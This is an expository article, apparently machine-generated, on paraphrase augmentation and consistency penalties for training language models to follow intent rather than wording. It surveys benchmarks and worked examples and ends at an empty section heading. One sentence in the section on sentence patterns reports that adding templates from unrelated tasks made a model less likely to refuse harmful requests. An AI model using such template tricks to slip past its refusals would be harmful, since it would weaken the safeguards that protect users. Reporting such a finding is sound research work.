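# Paraphrase augmentation as a way to make models follow intent rather than wording

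## What it means to follow intent rather than wording

Paraphrase augmentation is a method for training machine-learning models that take instructions in ordinary language. Developers write or generate several rewordings of an instruction in the training data and pair each one with the original's correct response. They use the method for language models, which produce text, and for robot policies, which turn camera images and a command into movements. Developers hope the model will learn to respond to what a person wants, however the person phrases it.

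The *intent* of an instruction is what the user wants done. Its *surface form* is how the user puts it, including the wording, syntax, tone and format. The lay summary of *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) illustrates the difference with a traveller at an airport who asks either "What is the fastest way to Terminal B?" or "My flight is boarding soon, is there a shortcut to Terminal B?" Someone at the information desk would give the same directions in both cases. The two questions are *paraphrases*, meaning they have different surface forms but the same intent.

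Now change one word of the first question: "What is the cheapest way to Terminal B?" The right answer may now be a free bus that takes twenty minutes longer. An instruction that someone has edited slightly, so that the correct response changes, is a *counterfactual instruction*. This one keeps seven of the original's eight words, whereas the paraphrase about the boarding flight keeps four. A model that went by resemblance between sentences would therefore group the wrong pair together. (People can also disagree about what a sentence asks for, though hardly in this case.)

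### Why ordinary training rewards shortcuts

Suppose an airport trains a model on old conversations in which nearly everyone who mentioned a boarding flight was at the north entrance, where the train is quickest. The word "boarding" then predicts the answer "take the train", but only by accident, and a model that relies on it will mislead a hurried traveller who writes from the south entrance. A feature that predicts the right response in the training data but does not determine it is called a *spurious correlation*, or shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the textbook example of an image classifier that uses a blue background as evidence of a boat.

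Ordinary training has no means of telling the two kinds of feature apart. Researchers call it empirical risk minimization, and Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, define it as the search for a model $f$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here each $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ is its correct response, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output $f(x_i)$ gets worse. The procedure pools all $n$ examples and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, so any feature that lowers the average is useful. Grunenwald and colleagues list negation words, rules of thumb about syntax and markers of dialect among the shortcuts that earlier studies had found in text.

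A small calculation shows how strongly training can push a model to rely on wording. The logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right response. Suppose the model has so far learned to narrow a request down to two equally likely responses, and that some phrase points to the right one in 90% of the training examples. If the model ignores the phrase, its average loss is 0.69. If it puts 90% of its probability on the response that the phrase suggests, the loss falls to 0.33, so training favors relying on the phrase. If the correlation later reverses, so that the phrase points to the wrong response 90% of the time, the same model's loss rises to 2.08, three times the loss from ignoring the phrase.

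When a request is clear, it already determines the response, so a model that has fully learned to read it gains nothing from a shortcut. But neural networks tend to pick up simple features, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of image models, notes that they even prefer shortcuts because of their simplicity. This preference may do no harm on data that resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves, for a regression model, that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on such data. A test set from the same source will then not expose this reliance.

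The same thing happens outside language. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, trained a model to predict what a robot's actions would lead to. Engineers can write those actions as target positions of the joints or as changes from the current position, and can convert between the two if they know the current position. The model picked the correct action 53% of the time with the notation it had seen in training, but only 15% of the time with the other. Karim and Chlon's explanation is that nothing in the training objective distinguishes a notation from a fact.

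### A definition in two halves

Language models usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so even an identical prompt can get two different replies. Kunievsky and Evans therefore define intent comprehension in terms of distributions. Write $\tau(p)$ for the intent behind a prompt $p$, and $\pi_p$ for the distribution of the model's responses to it. The model understands intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts $p$ and $q$:

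- *Consistency*: when the two prompts share an intent, so that $\tau(p) = \tau(q)$, the model responds to both with the same distribution, $\pi_p = \pi_q$.
- *Sensitivity*: when their intents differ, the distributions differ too, $\pi_p \neq \pi_q$.

Consistency is nearly worthless without sensitivity, the second condition. A model that replies "take the train" to everything is perfectly consistent, because it gives identical responses to any two paraphrases, but it ignores what the user wants. A model can also be perfectly sensitive but have no consistency, if it gives a different reply to every new wording.

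Neither condition requires the answers to be right, and Kunievsky and Evans intend this. A model whose economic data stop in 2020 may give the same outdated figure for 2023 however one phrases the question, and they count this as understanding the question while lacking the facts. A model can therefore score high on consistency and still perform poorly. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same ordering puzzle in two presentations and counted a pair as invariant when the model got both right or both wrong, so errors on both versions could keep that measure high.

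Taken literally, the definition is also too strict, since a model that answers "three" to one wording and "3" to another would fail it. Kunievsky and Evans instead let an evaluator decide which prompts share an intent and what value each response has, and then compare the distributions of values. They also allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that distributions for the same intent may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ and those for different intents must differ by more.

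Defining "the same intent" is a harder problem. Kunievsky and Evans identify an intent with the distribution of responses that the user expects. On this view, a question about whether a fair coin lands heads and a question about whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive have the same intent, provided both ask for a 1 or a 0. This is an odd use of the word, but it keeps the sensitivity condition from failing when two quite different requests have the same correct answer. However, they add that prompts share an intent if they reliably elicit the same output distribution *from the model*, which makes consistency true by definition. The experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers fix the intents before any model answers.

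### Splitting the variance

To measure the two halves together, Kunievsky and Evans ask where the variation in a model's answers comes from. Let $v$ be the numerical value of a response, $I$ the intent and $p$ the particular prompt. The total variance then splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}_I(E[v \mid I]) + E_I[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])] + E[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)]$$

The first term measures how far the average answer moves when the intent changes. The second measures how far it moves between phrasings of one intent, which Kunievsky and Evans call articulation. The third, the residual, measures the spread among repeated answers to the same prompt. Dividing each term by the total gives three shares that add up to one.

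Suppose a model scores 1.0 and 0.8 on two phrasings of intent A, and 0.2 and 0.0 on two phrasings of intent B, with no randomness in its answers. The averages for the two intents are 0.9 and 0.1. Each lies 0.4 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance due to intent is 0.4² = 0.16. Within each intent, the phrasings lie 0.1 from their average, so the variance due to articulation is 0.1² = 0.01. Intent therefore accounts for 94% of the total variance of 0.17, and articulation for 6%.

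A model that barely reacts to its instructions might have average scores of 0.55 and 0.53 for intent A and 0.47 and 0.45 for intent B, with random variation between repeated answers bringing the total variance to 0.1. Every difference between prompts is a tenth of what it was before, so the variances due to intent and articulation are a hundredth of what they were, at 0.0016 and 0.0001. Intent now accounts for only 1.6% of the total variance, so the model barely responds to intent, even though it looks very consistent across wordings because articulation accounts for only 0.1%.

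Kunievsky and Evans combine the shares into an index that accounts for this. They first compute the *meaningful variability share*, which is the intent share divided by the sum of the intent and articulation shares. It is 94% for both models above, so by itself it doesn't distinguish them. The *intent comprehension index* is the harmonic mean of that ratio and the intent share, so it is low if either is low. The first model scores 0.94 and the second 0.03.

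The method compares phrasings only by their average answers. If one wording produced estimates close to 50 and another produced estimates scattered from 0 to 100 with the same mean, the articulation term would be zero even though the two wordings would not meet the definition of consistency.

### What Llama and Gemma models did

A question with a single correct answer may leave no variance to split, so Kunievsky and Evans used questions that call for rough estimates. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, write 24 questions, each with one gap, in each of five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. In a typical question, the model estimates how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of some activity. Filling the gap with twelve different activities, such as walking, swimming and typing, produces twelve intents. Because the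 rest of the sentence stays fixed, the twelve versions are counterfactual instructions in the sense above.

The researchers produced the rewordings by back-translation. GPT-4.1 translated each question through two other languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning and the speaker's perspective had survived. Every chain included Chinese, Japanese or Arabic because these languages are far from English in structure and vocabulary. From 500 candidates per question, the researchers kept the ten that differed most, as measured by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Five open models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families answered each combination of filler and rewording 25 times, giving 1,772,492 usable answers.

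Two people checked a random sample of 200 rewordings against the originals. One judged that 95% preserved the intent, the other 91%. At least one of them rejected 25 of the rewordings, though both rejected only three, so some of the rewordings that the study counts as changes in wording alone probably also changed the request slightly.

In the two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, intent accounted for about 20% of the variance, and most of the rest was residual. In the three larger models (Gemma with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Llama with 70 billion), it accounted for about 50%. Larger models did not consistently do better. The index scores of the 70-billion Llama and the 12-billion Gemma differed only modestly. The 70-billion Llama had the highest intent share in transportation and in health and nutrition, while the 27-billion Gemma led in the other three domains. Developers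 also trained the two families differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

Three individual questions show how different the patterns can be:

| Model and question | Intent | Articulation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B: bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| Llama 70B: average daily waiting time, in various settings | 76% | 14% | 9% |
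| Gemma 27B: monthly hours a city's social planning department spends on a task | 16% | 69% | 14% |

In the last case, some wordings of the same question about event coordination produced estimates of around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others well over 100.

The larger models were also more sensitive to articulation than the small ones, and the small models had a higher meaningful variability share. Kunievsky and Evans warn against crediting the small models for this because, as the second worked example shows, a model that hardly responds to anything hardly responds to wording. They interpret the larger models' sensitivity as overfitting to surface form, but it may also come from imperfect paraphrases. Kunievsky and Evans argue that drift in meaning affects all models alike, since all saw the same prompts, but a model that is more sensitive to meaning should react more to a small real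 change in the request. The size of the articulation share is also uncertain. Averaged over the models, it is about 16% in one robustness check and about 27% in another, while the intent share stays between 38% and 45%.

A smaller experiment used loan decisions instead of estimates, and entropy (a measure of unpredictability that works for categories) instead of variance. Twelve invented applicants served as the intents. The Gemma models' decisions depended mostly on the applicant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's decisions also depended strongly on the applicant, but some rewordings of the bank's instructions shifted its decision on the same person.

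These models are older and fairly small. Newer ones are much more capable, but wording still affects their answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on easy questions grouped into sets of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all four tries at all four variants had to be right. Part of that gap comes from randomness between tries. The variants may also have different answers, so models must notice differences that change the answer as well as be consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removed the randomness and tested 13 models, mostly older ones, on strict paraphrases. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models up to 23% of individual questions switched between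 right and wrong.

The cleanest evidence on recent models comes from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the latter with its reasoning switched off. Each prompt asked for an exact length, using either "Answer using exactly N words" or "Your answer should have no length other than N words". All five human annotators took both sentences to require exactly N words. Across eleven models, compliance was 49.2% with the first wording and 36.9% with the second.

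## How models come to depend on wording

Suppose the airport collects 1,000 training examples, 250 each about directions, food, lost property and flight times. The employee who writes the direction questions always uses the sentence "Where is X located?", and nobody else uses it. The pattern appears in every direction question but in only a quarter of the whole dataset. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls a sentence pattern spuriously predictive in a subject area when it is much more frequent there than in the whole dataset.

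The imbalance is useful to a model because every question with the pattern asks for directions. Before reading a question, the model can assign a probability of only 25% to directions being the right answer. Once it detects the pattern, that probability is 100%, and it only has to find the name of the place. Two rules therefore fit the data. The model can work out what the traveller wants and respond to that, or it can detect the pattern and give directions to whatever place the sentence names. Both rules produce the same answers on all 1,000 examples, so they have the same loss.

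The rules give different results only on new sentences. "Where is coffee cheapest near Gate 12?" looks much like the pattern, so the shortcut may send a traveller who wants coffee to Gate 12, which is a failure of sensitivity. "How do I get to Gate 12?" lacks the pattern, so the shortcut gives no answer, which is a failure of consistency.

Writing ten sentences for directions instead of one would make the model less likely to fail on an unfamiliar phrasing. But if no other kind of request used those ten sentences, any one of them would still be enough to identify the kind of request. Real training data can have this pattern. FlanV2, a large public collection of instructions, matches each task to its own fixed set of templates.

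### Training a model on sentence patterns

Shaib and colleagues deliberately created this situation. They took pairs of names, such as Catalonia and Spain, from TRex, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each pair belongs to a relation (country, capital, occupation, genre and so on), and the relations fall into four domains: places, people, organizations and creative works. They gave each relation a single *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the sentences vague, avoiding words like "located" that would hint at geography. The model saw the first name and the sentence, and had to supply the second name.

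The researchers trained OLMo-2 models, a family of open language models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples, then tested the models with five kinds of prompt. Exact prompts repeat the training sentence. Synonym, antonym and disfluent prompts keep its sequence of parts of speech but replace its words with similar words, opposites or random words. Paraphrase prompts keep the meaning but change the sentence structure. In the cross-domain tests, they put a pair from one domain into a template from another, such as a place and its country into the sentence for artistic genres.

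The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning, with the sample sentences for the country relation.

| Prompt | Sample wording | Within domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
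| Disfluent | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Switching to another domain's template thus cuts the model's accuracy by more than half. The model cannot simply have memorized that Catalonia goes with Spain, because then the template would make no difference. Larger models did not avoid this drop, since the smallest model's accuracy also fell by more than half, from 0.93 to 0.42. Larger models did handle paraphrases within the domain better, with accuracy rising from 0.53 to 0.75 to 0.84.

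Given Catalonia in the template for "instance of", a relation that links a thing to its category, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". This may not be a mistake, because the sentences are so vague that only the template indicates whether to name a country or a category. A person who had studied the same 21,606 sentences might well answer "province" too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models readily learn to treat a sentence pattern as a signal, but much weaker evidence that the pattern overrides meaning, since the sentences contain hardly any meaning to override.

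Shaib and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion, mainly because the model scores as well on antonym prompts as on synonyms. But the phrase "lack a superficial detachment" in the sample antonym prompt is a double negative, so the prompt's meaning stays close to that of the original sentence. The disfluent prompts have the same sequence of parts of speech as the training sentences, so a model that relied on grammar alone should do well on them, but this one scores 0.13. It must have used some of the words as well, perhaps the small ones. The sample antonym prompt shares "is", "to", "a" and "with" with the original, while the disfluent prompt shares only "to".

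The researchers also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They asked each model to judge the sentiment of tweets, using templates from FlanV2. If a model answered correctly with a template, they counted that template as in-domain for the tweet, and otherwise as cross-domain. Then they reworded the templates. When the rewording used synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, this way of sorting makes a gap likely whatever its cause, because the cross-domain templates are the ones the model had already failed with. As Shaib and colleagues acknowledge, it is also unknown whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2. In a further experiment, a model was often less likely to refuse harmful requests when the researchers added templates from unrelated tasks.

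### How much rewording still matters

Early measurements showed that commercial and open models could also depend heavily on phrasing, even though they learn from far more varied text than these 21,606 sentences. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. A common way to score multiple-choice questions automatically is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, without looking at what it would write. Scored this way, Google's Gemma 2 got between 25% and 90% of a set of school science questions right, depending on the template. When a second language model scored the written answers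 instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

Faghih and colleagues found that a model's average accuracy can stay steady across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. People checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the science questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the figure was 48%.

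Wording can also affect the form of an answer more than its content. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON. They wrote one base prompt and three paraphrases of it, and ran each three times. With one paraphrase, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category as it did with the base prompt for 94% of the items, but the share of its replies that contained readable JSON fell from 99% to 31%. Repeated runs of the base prompt gave nearly identical results, so chance does not explain the drop. Five of the eight models produced readable JSON at least 84% of the time under every wording.

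These paraphrases may not be equivalent, however. The base prompt asks for "a list" of three trigger terms, meaning words from the article that indicate its category. Qwen failed on two of the paraphrases, both of which omit the word "list". In the failed reply that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the three terms lack the brackets that would make them a list. The remaining paraphrase keeps the word, and 98% of Qwen's replies to it were readable. The missing detail may therefore explain some of the collapse. Llama 3 8B does not fit this explanation, since it failed on the paraphrase that keeps "list" and did well on one that omits it.

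Larger models also make mistakes on instructions about form. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It also tested them on nine near-equivalents of each prompt: three rewordings, three versions with an extra requirement, and three with a changed requirement or task. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. It satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts, but got all ten versions right for only 78.4% of them.

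Requiring ten successes in a row makes any error rate look worse. A model that failed 4.1% of the time, independently on each prompt, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 does better than that because its failures cluster on the same tasks. To isolate the effect of wording, it is more useful to compare the groups of four, each made up of the original and three variants of one kind:

| Share of cases in which the model got every prompt right | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
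|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Original and three changed requirements or tasks | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| Original and three extra requirements | 86.5% | 80.0% |

In about 30 of the 541 cases, GPT-5 responded correctly to the original prompt but failed on at least one rewording. Small changes to the request itself caused more failures, particularly in the Llama model. Many of these changed prompts are counterfactual instructions, because "around 450 words" calls for a different response from "at least 400 words". In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn successes into failures.

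Newer models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kelly and colleagues measured a fall from 96–98% to 85.8% in the five best models, and this fall has two sources. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on just one and solved the other three on all six tries. These failures may not reflect dependence on surface form, because different models tend to fail on the same variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, which suggests that it was harder than the others.

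Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which has little to do with language. On text puzzles about arithmetic and symbols, GPT-6.2 Astra answered every variant correctly on every try in 98.3% of groups. Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that made at least one model fail, so their results overstate how often everyday rewording causes errors.

One type of error does match the mechanism described above. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. A famous riddle appears many times in training data with the same answer, so its wording predicts that answer very well unless someone has altered the riddle.

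### Which changes matter most

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) applied 26 linguistic types of paraphrase to the instructions for 120 tasks and tested five open models. Changes to vocabulary and syntax raised scores the most, by medians of 1.26% and 1.19%. These effects are small and do not generalize well. Changes to word forms, such as replacing "should" with "must", improved summaries by 23.6% for one large model, Command R+, but made them about 16% worse for two small ones. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to wording, although Command R+ was the most sensitive of all.

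Some of the gains probably come from extra information. In one of the paper's examples, "Determine how people feel about this text" becomes an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The new version adds a list of the permitted answers.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrases with three cruder kinds of change. Word-level noise includes typos, missing words and stray spaces. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The figures are the percentage points a model loses under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

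| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Noise hurts every model, and padding especially hurts the small Llama. Paraphrases lower most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 is the exception, but it was run with minimal reasoning, which probably understates its ability. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues warn that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. People's own rewordings could be harder for the models.

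Other results for small models are less reassuring. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points when paraphrases replaced the original questions. Those questions came from ARC, the source of the science questions above and one of the six benchmarks in Brittlebench. The two studies used different models and paraphrases, and it is unclear which difference matters.

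Strong models can be steady when a question that asks for a choice instead of a fact is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presents models with dilemmas such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolor painting in from the rain first. Across 262 paraphrased dilemmas, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living being first. Individual choices may still have changed in both directions, offsetting each other, as with Gemma 2's science answers.

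If models depend on phrasings from their training data, paraphrases that resemble those data more closely should work better. Wahle and colleagues tested this by searching 350 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word) for the passage closest to each prompt. Most of the successful paraphrases were no closer to the web text than the original prompts. This is a weak test because models learn which phrasing goes with which task from instruction data, and general web text is a poor substitute for those data. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews more direct evidence, in which models trained to follow instructions did consistently worse on valid instructions whose phrasing was not in their training data.

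## What training on paraphrases does to the learning objective

If models do worse on phrasings that their training data lack, developers can add the missing phrasings. This changes the training objective only slightly. Suppose a developer has $n$ instructions and $K$ wordings of each, including the original. Write $x_{ik}$ for wording $k$ of instruction $i$, and $y_i$ for the correct response, which all $K$ wordings share. Training then minimizes the *augmented loss*:

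$$L_{\text{aug}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(f(x_{ik}), y_i)$$

The formula has no term that compares two wordings. A developer could shuffle all $nK$ examples, lose track of which are paraphrases of each other, and still have the same objective. But the objective favors consistency indirectly. Suppose a model gives the right response a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under another. The logarithmic losses are 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.31. A model that gave the right response a probability of 75% under both wordings would have a slightly lower average loss, 0.29.

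With squared loss, the effect is exact. If $\bar f$ is the model's average answer over the $K$ wordings of one instruction, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(y - f(x_k))^2 = (y - \bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f(x_k) - \bar f)^2$$

The first term on the right measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second measures how much the answers vary across wordings, so the augmented loss already penalizes inconsistency. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) describes the same two effects, averaging and a variance penalty, for a family of classifiers.

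This works only if training averages the losses rather than the predictions. In *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, Botev, Bauer and De (2022) trained image classifiers on cropped and mirrored copies of photographs. Using eight copies of each picture and averaging the losses raised accuracy from 78.2% to 79.3%. When they instead averaged the predicted probabilities and computed a single loss from the result, accuracy fell to 76.6%. With averaged predictions, a confident prediction on one copy could make up for a poor one on another.

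### A regression with two features

A small example shows how the augmented loss affects a shortcut. Let $y$ be +1 if the right answer is "take the train" and −1 if it is "take the bus", with both equally likely. The model's first input is a meaning feature $m$, which is $y$ plus random noise of variance 1 because the model reads requests imperfectly. Its second input is a style feature $s$, which is +1 if the traveller mentions a boarding flight and −1 otherwise, and equals $y$ in 90% of the examples. The model predicts $y$ as $am + bs$, with the weights $a$ and $b$ fitted by least squares.

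The solution depends on a few averages. The average of $m^2$ is 2, $s^2$ is always 1, and $my$ averages 1. Both $sy$ and $ms$ average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives

$$2a + 0.8b = 1, \qquad 0.8a + b = 0.8$$

so $a = 0.265$ and $b = 0.588$. Style gets more than twice the weight of meaning, simply because it is the less noisy guide. (Without noise in $m$, the weights would be 1 and 0, and there would be no problem to solve.)

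Suppose that paraphrasing makes the style random, so that half of all travellers mention a flight whatever the right answer is. The averages of $sy$ and $ms$ drop to zero, the equations become $2a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the model no longer uses the shortcut. If some examples keep their original wording, the model still uses it to some extent. The last two columns of the table give the mean squared error on data like the original and on data where style equals $y$ only 10% of the time.

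| Share of examples with original wording | Weight on meaning | Weight on style | Error, original data | Error, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.26 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 0.457 | 0.217 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.494 | 0.081 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row shows the result of keeping each original and adding four paraphrases. This gives most of the benefit of augmentation but also most of the harm, raising the error on data like the original from 0.26 to 0.44. A developer who tested only on such data would conclude that augmentation makes the model worse.

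The example also assumes that the paraphrases have no style of their own. If a paraphrasing program mentions the flight in 70% of the train questions and 30% of the bus questions, the average of $sy$ is still 0.4. Style then has a weight of 0.217 even if every example is paraphrased.

A robot experiment provides weak evidence in the same direction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenVLA, a robot policy originally trained on only one wording per task. Rewording instructions at test time still lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points when they had replaced the wording in half of the training samples, but raised it by 2 points when they had replaced the wording in all of them. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference may be due to chance.

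### Penalizing disagreement directly

Developers can also write the comparison between wordings into the objective. They compute the ordinary loss on the original wording $x_i$ and add a *consistency penalty*:

$$L_{\text{con}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} D(f(x_i), f(x_{ik}))$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and is zero when they are identical, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term does not include the correct response, so developers can apply it to instructions for which they have no answer. However, they need to know which wordings are paraphrases of each other, and *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) points out that they do not always have this information.

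For a language model, the output is a sequence of tokens, which makes $D$ less obvious. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tests a method called PPCL, which averages the model's next-token probabilities over all positions in the correct response. It then compares the averages $p$ and $q$ for two wordings by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac12 KL(p \,\|\, r) + \tfrac12 KL(q \,\|\, r), \qquad r = \tfrac12(p + q)$$

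where $KL(p\,\|\,r)$, the sum of $p\ln(p/r)$ over all tokens, measures how far $p$ is from $r$. Because the averaging comes first, this penalty can miss some differences. If one wording makes "left" likely and then "right", and the other makes "right" likely and then "left", the averages are the same but the directions are not.

In the regression, an original and its paraphrase differ only in style, so their predictions differ by $b(s - s')$. If the new style is random, the average squared difference is $2b^2$. Adding a penalty of $2\lambda b^2$ to the squared error on the original data reduces the weight on style from 0.588 to 0.149 when $\lambda = 1$, and to 0.019 when $\lambda = 10$. A strong enough penalty removes the shortcut even if most paraphrases don't change the style. But with the augmented loss, style would still have a weight of 0.40 if four out of five examples kept their original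 style.

But the penalty is useless by itself. In the regression, $2b^2$ is zero whenever $b$ is zero, whether the weight on meaning is 0.5, 0 or −5. More generally, a model that replies "take the train" to everything has $D = 0$ for every pair, which is the lowest possible value.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found this problem in MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, rewording changed its answer 14.6% of the time. In one case, it confidently answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards "no" for "Is pleural fluid present?" Training with a consistency penalty alone made it answer "Yes" to every question, with accuracy no better than chance. They then added the log loss of the correct answer under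 both wordings, which is the augmented loss for $K = 2$ up to a constant factor. After this training, rewording changed the model's answer 4.4% of the time, and its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 84.2% before training.

### Whether the penalty adds anything

In theory, the penalty has an advantage over the augmented loss when data are scarce. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, analyzed linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where the alterations affect $d_{\text{aug}}$ dimensions of the data without changing the right answer. With an infinitely strong penalty, the expected excess error is $(d - d_{\text{aug}})\sigma^2/N$. With the augmented loss, it is $(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\sigma^2/N$, where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$. For 30 features, 50 examples, a noise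 variance of 1 and alterations in 25 dimensions, the error is 0.1 with the penalty and between 0.1 and 0.6 with the augmented loss. The difference arises because the penalty forces the model to ignore those 25 dimensions, which a model trained with the augmented loss has to learn to do from noisy data.

In their image experiments, the gain was small. A classifier trained on 10,000 labeled pictures reached 70.6% accuracy with a well-chosen penalty and 69.4% with the augmented loss. A penalty four times as strong lowered accuracy to 68.7%. Botev and colleagues also found a small gain, from 79.3% to 80.1%, when they added a penalty to the augmented loss.

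For instructions, the penalty has so far added almost nothing to the benefit of training on paraphrases. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four language models of up to 8 billion parameters on many templates per task in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026). On tasks like those in training, this alone brought the outputs for different templates two to five times closer together than training on one template did. Adding the PPCL penalty brought them slightly closer in the two Llama models but not in the two Qwen models, and that advantage disappeared on new kinds of task. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty, which made the robot policy's outputs for the two wordings nearly identical. But the policy succeeded on 81.6% of reworded instructions with the penalty and 83.6% with paraphrases alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

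These results are compatible with the theory. Yang and colleagues used the penalty instead of the augmented loss, whereas both instruction experiments added the penalty to training that already included paraphrases with correct responses. Such training penalizes inconsistency by itself, as the formula for squared loss shows. It is less clear why the extra penalty helped with images.

Images and instructions also seem to differ in how training should combine the variants. Botev and colleagues' image classifiers did better when each update included several variants of a picture, but Sadrieh and Štefánik generally got better results with instructions when each update used a single template. They found that the updates for different templates had conflicting signs on 57% to 64% of the model's parameters, but still pointed in broadly similar directions overall. Their average cosine similarity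 was 0.54, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

### Counterfactual invariance

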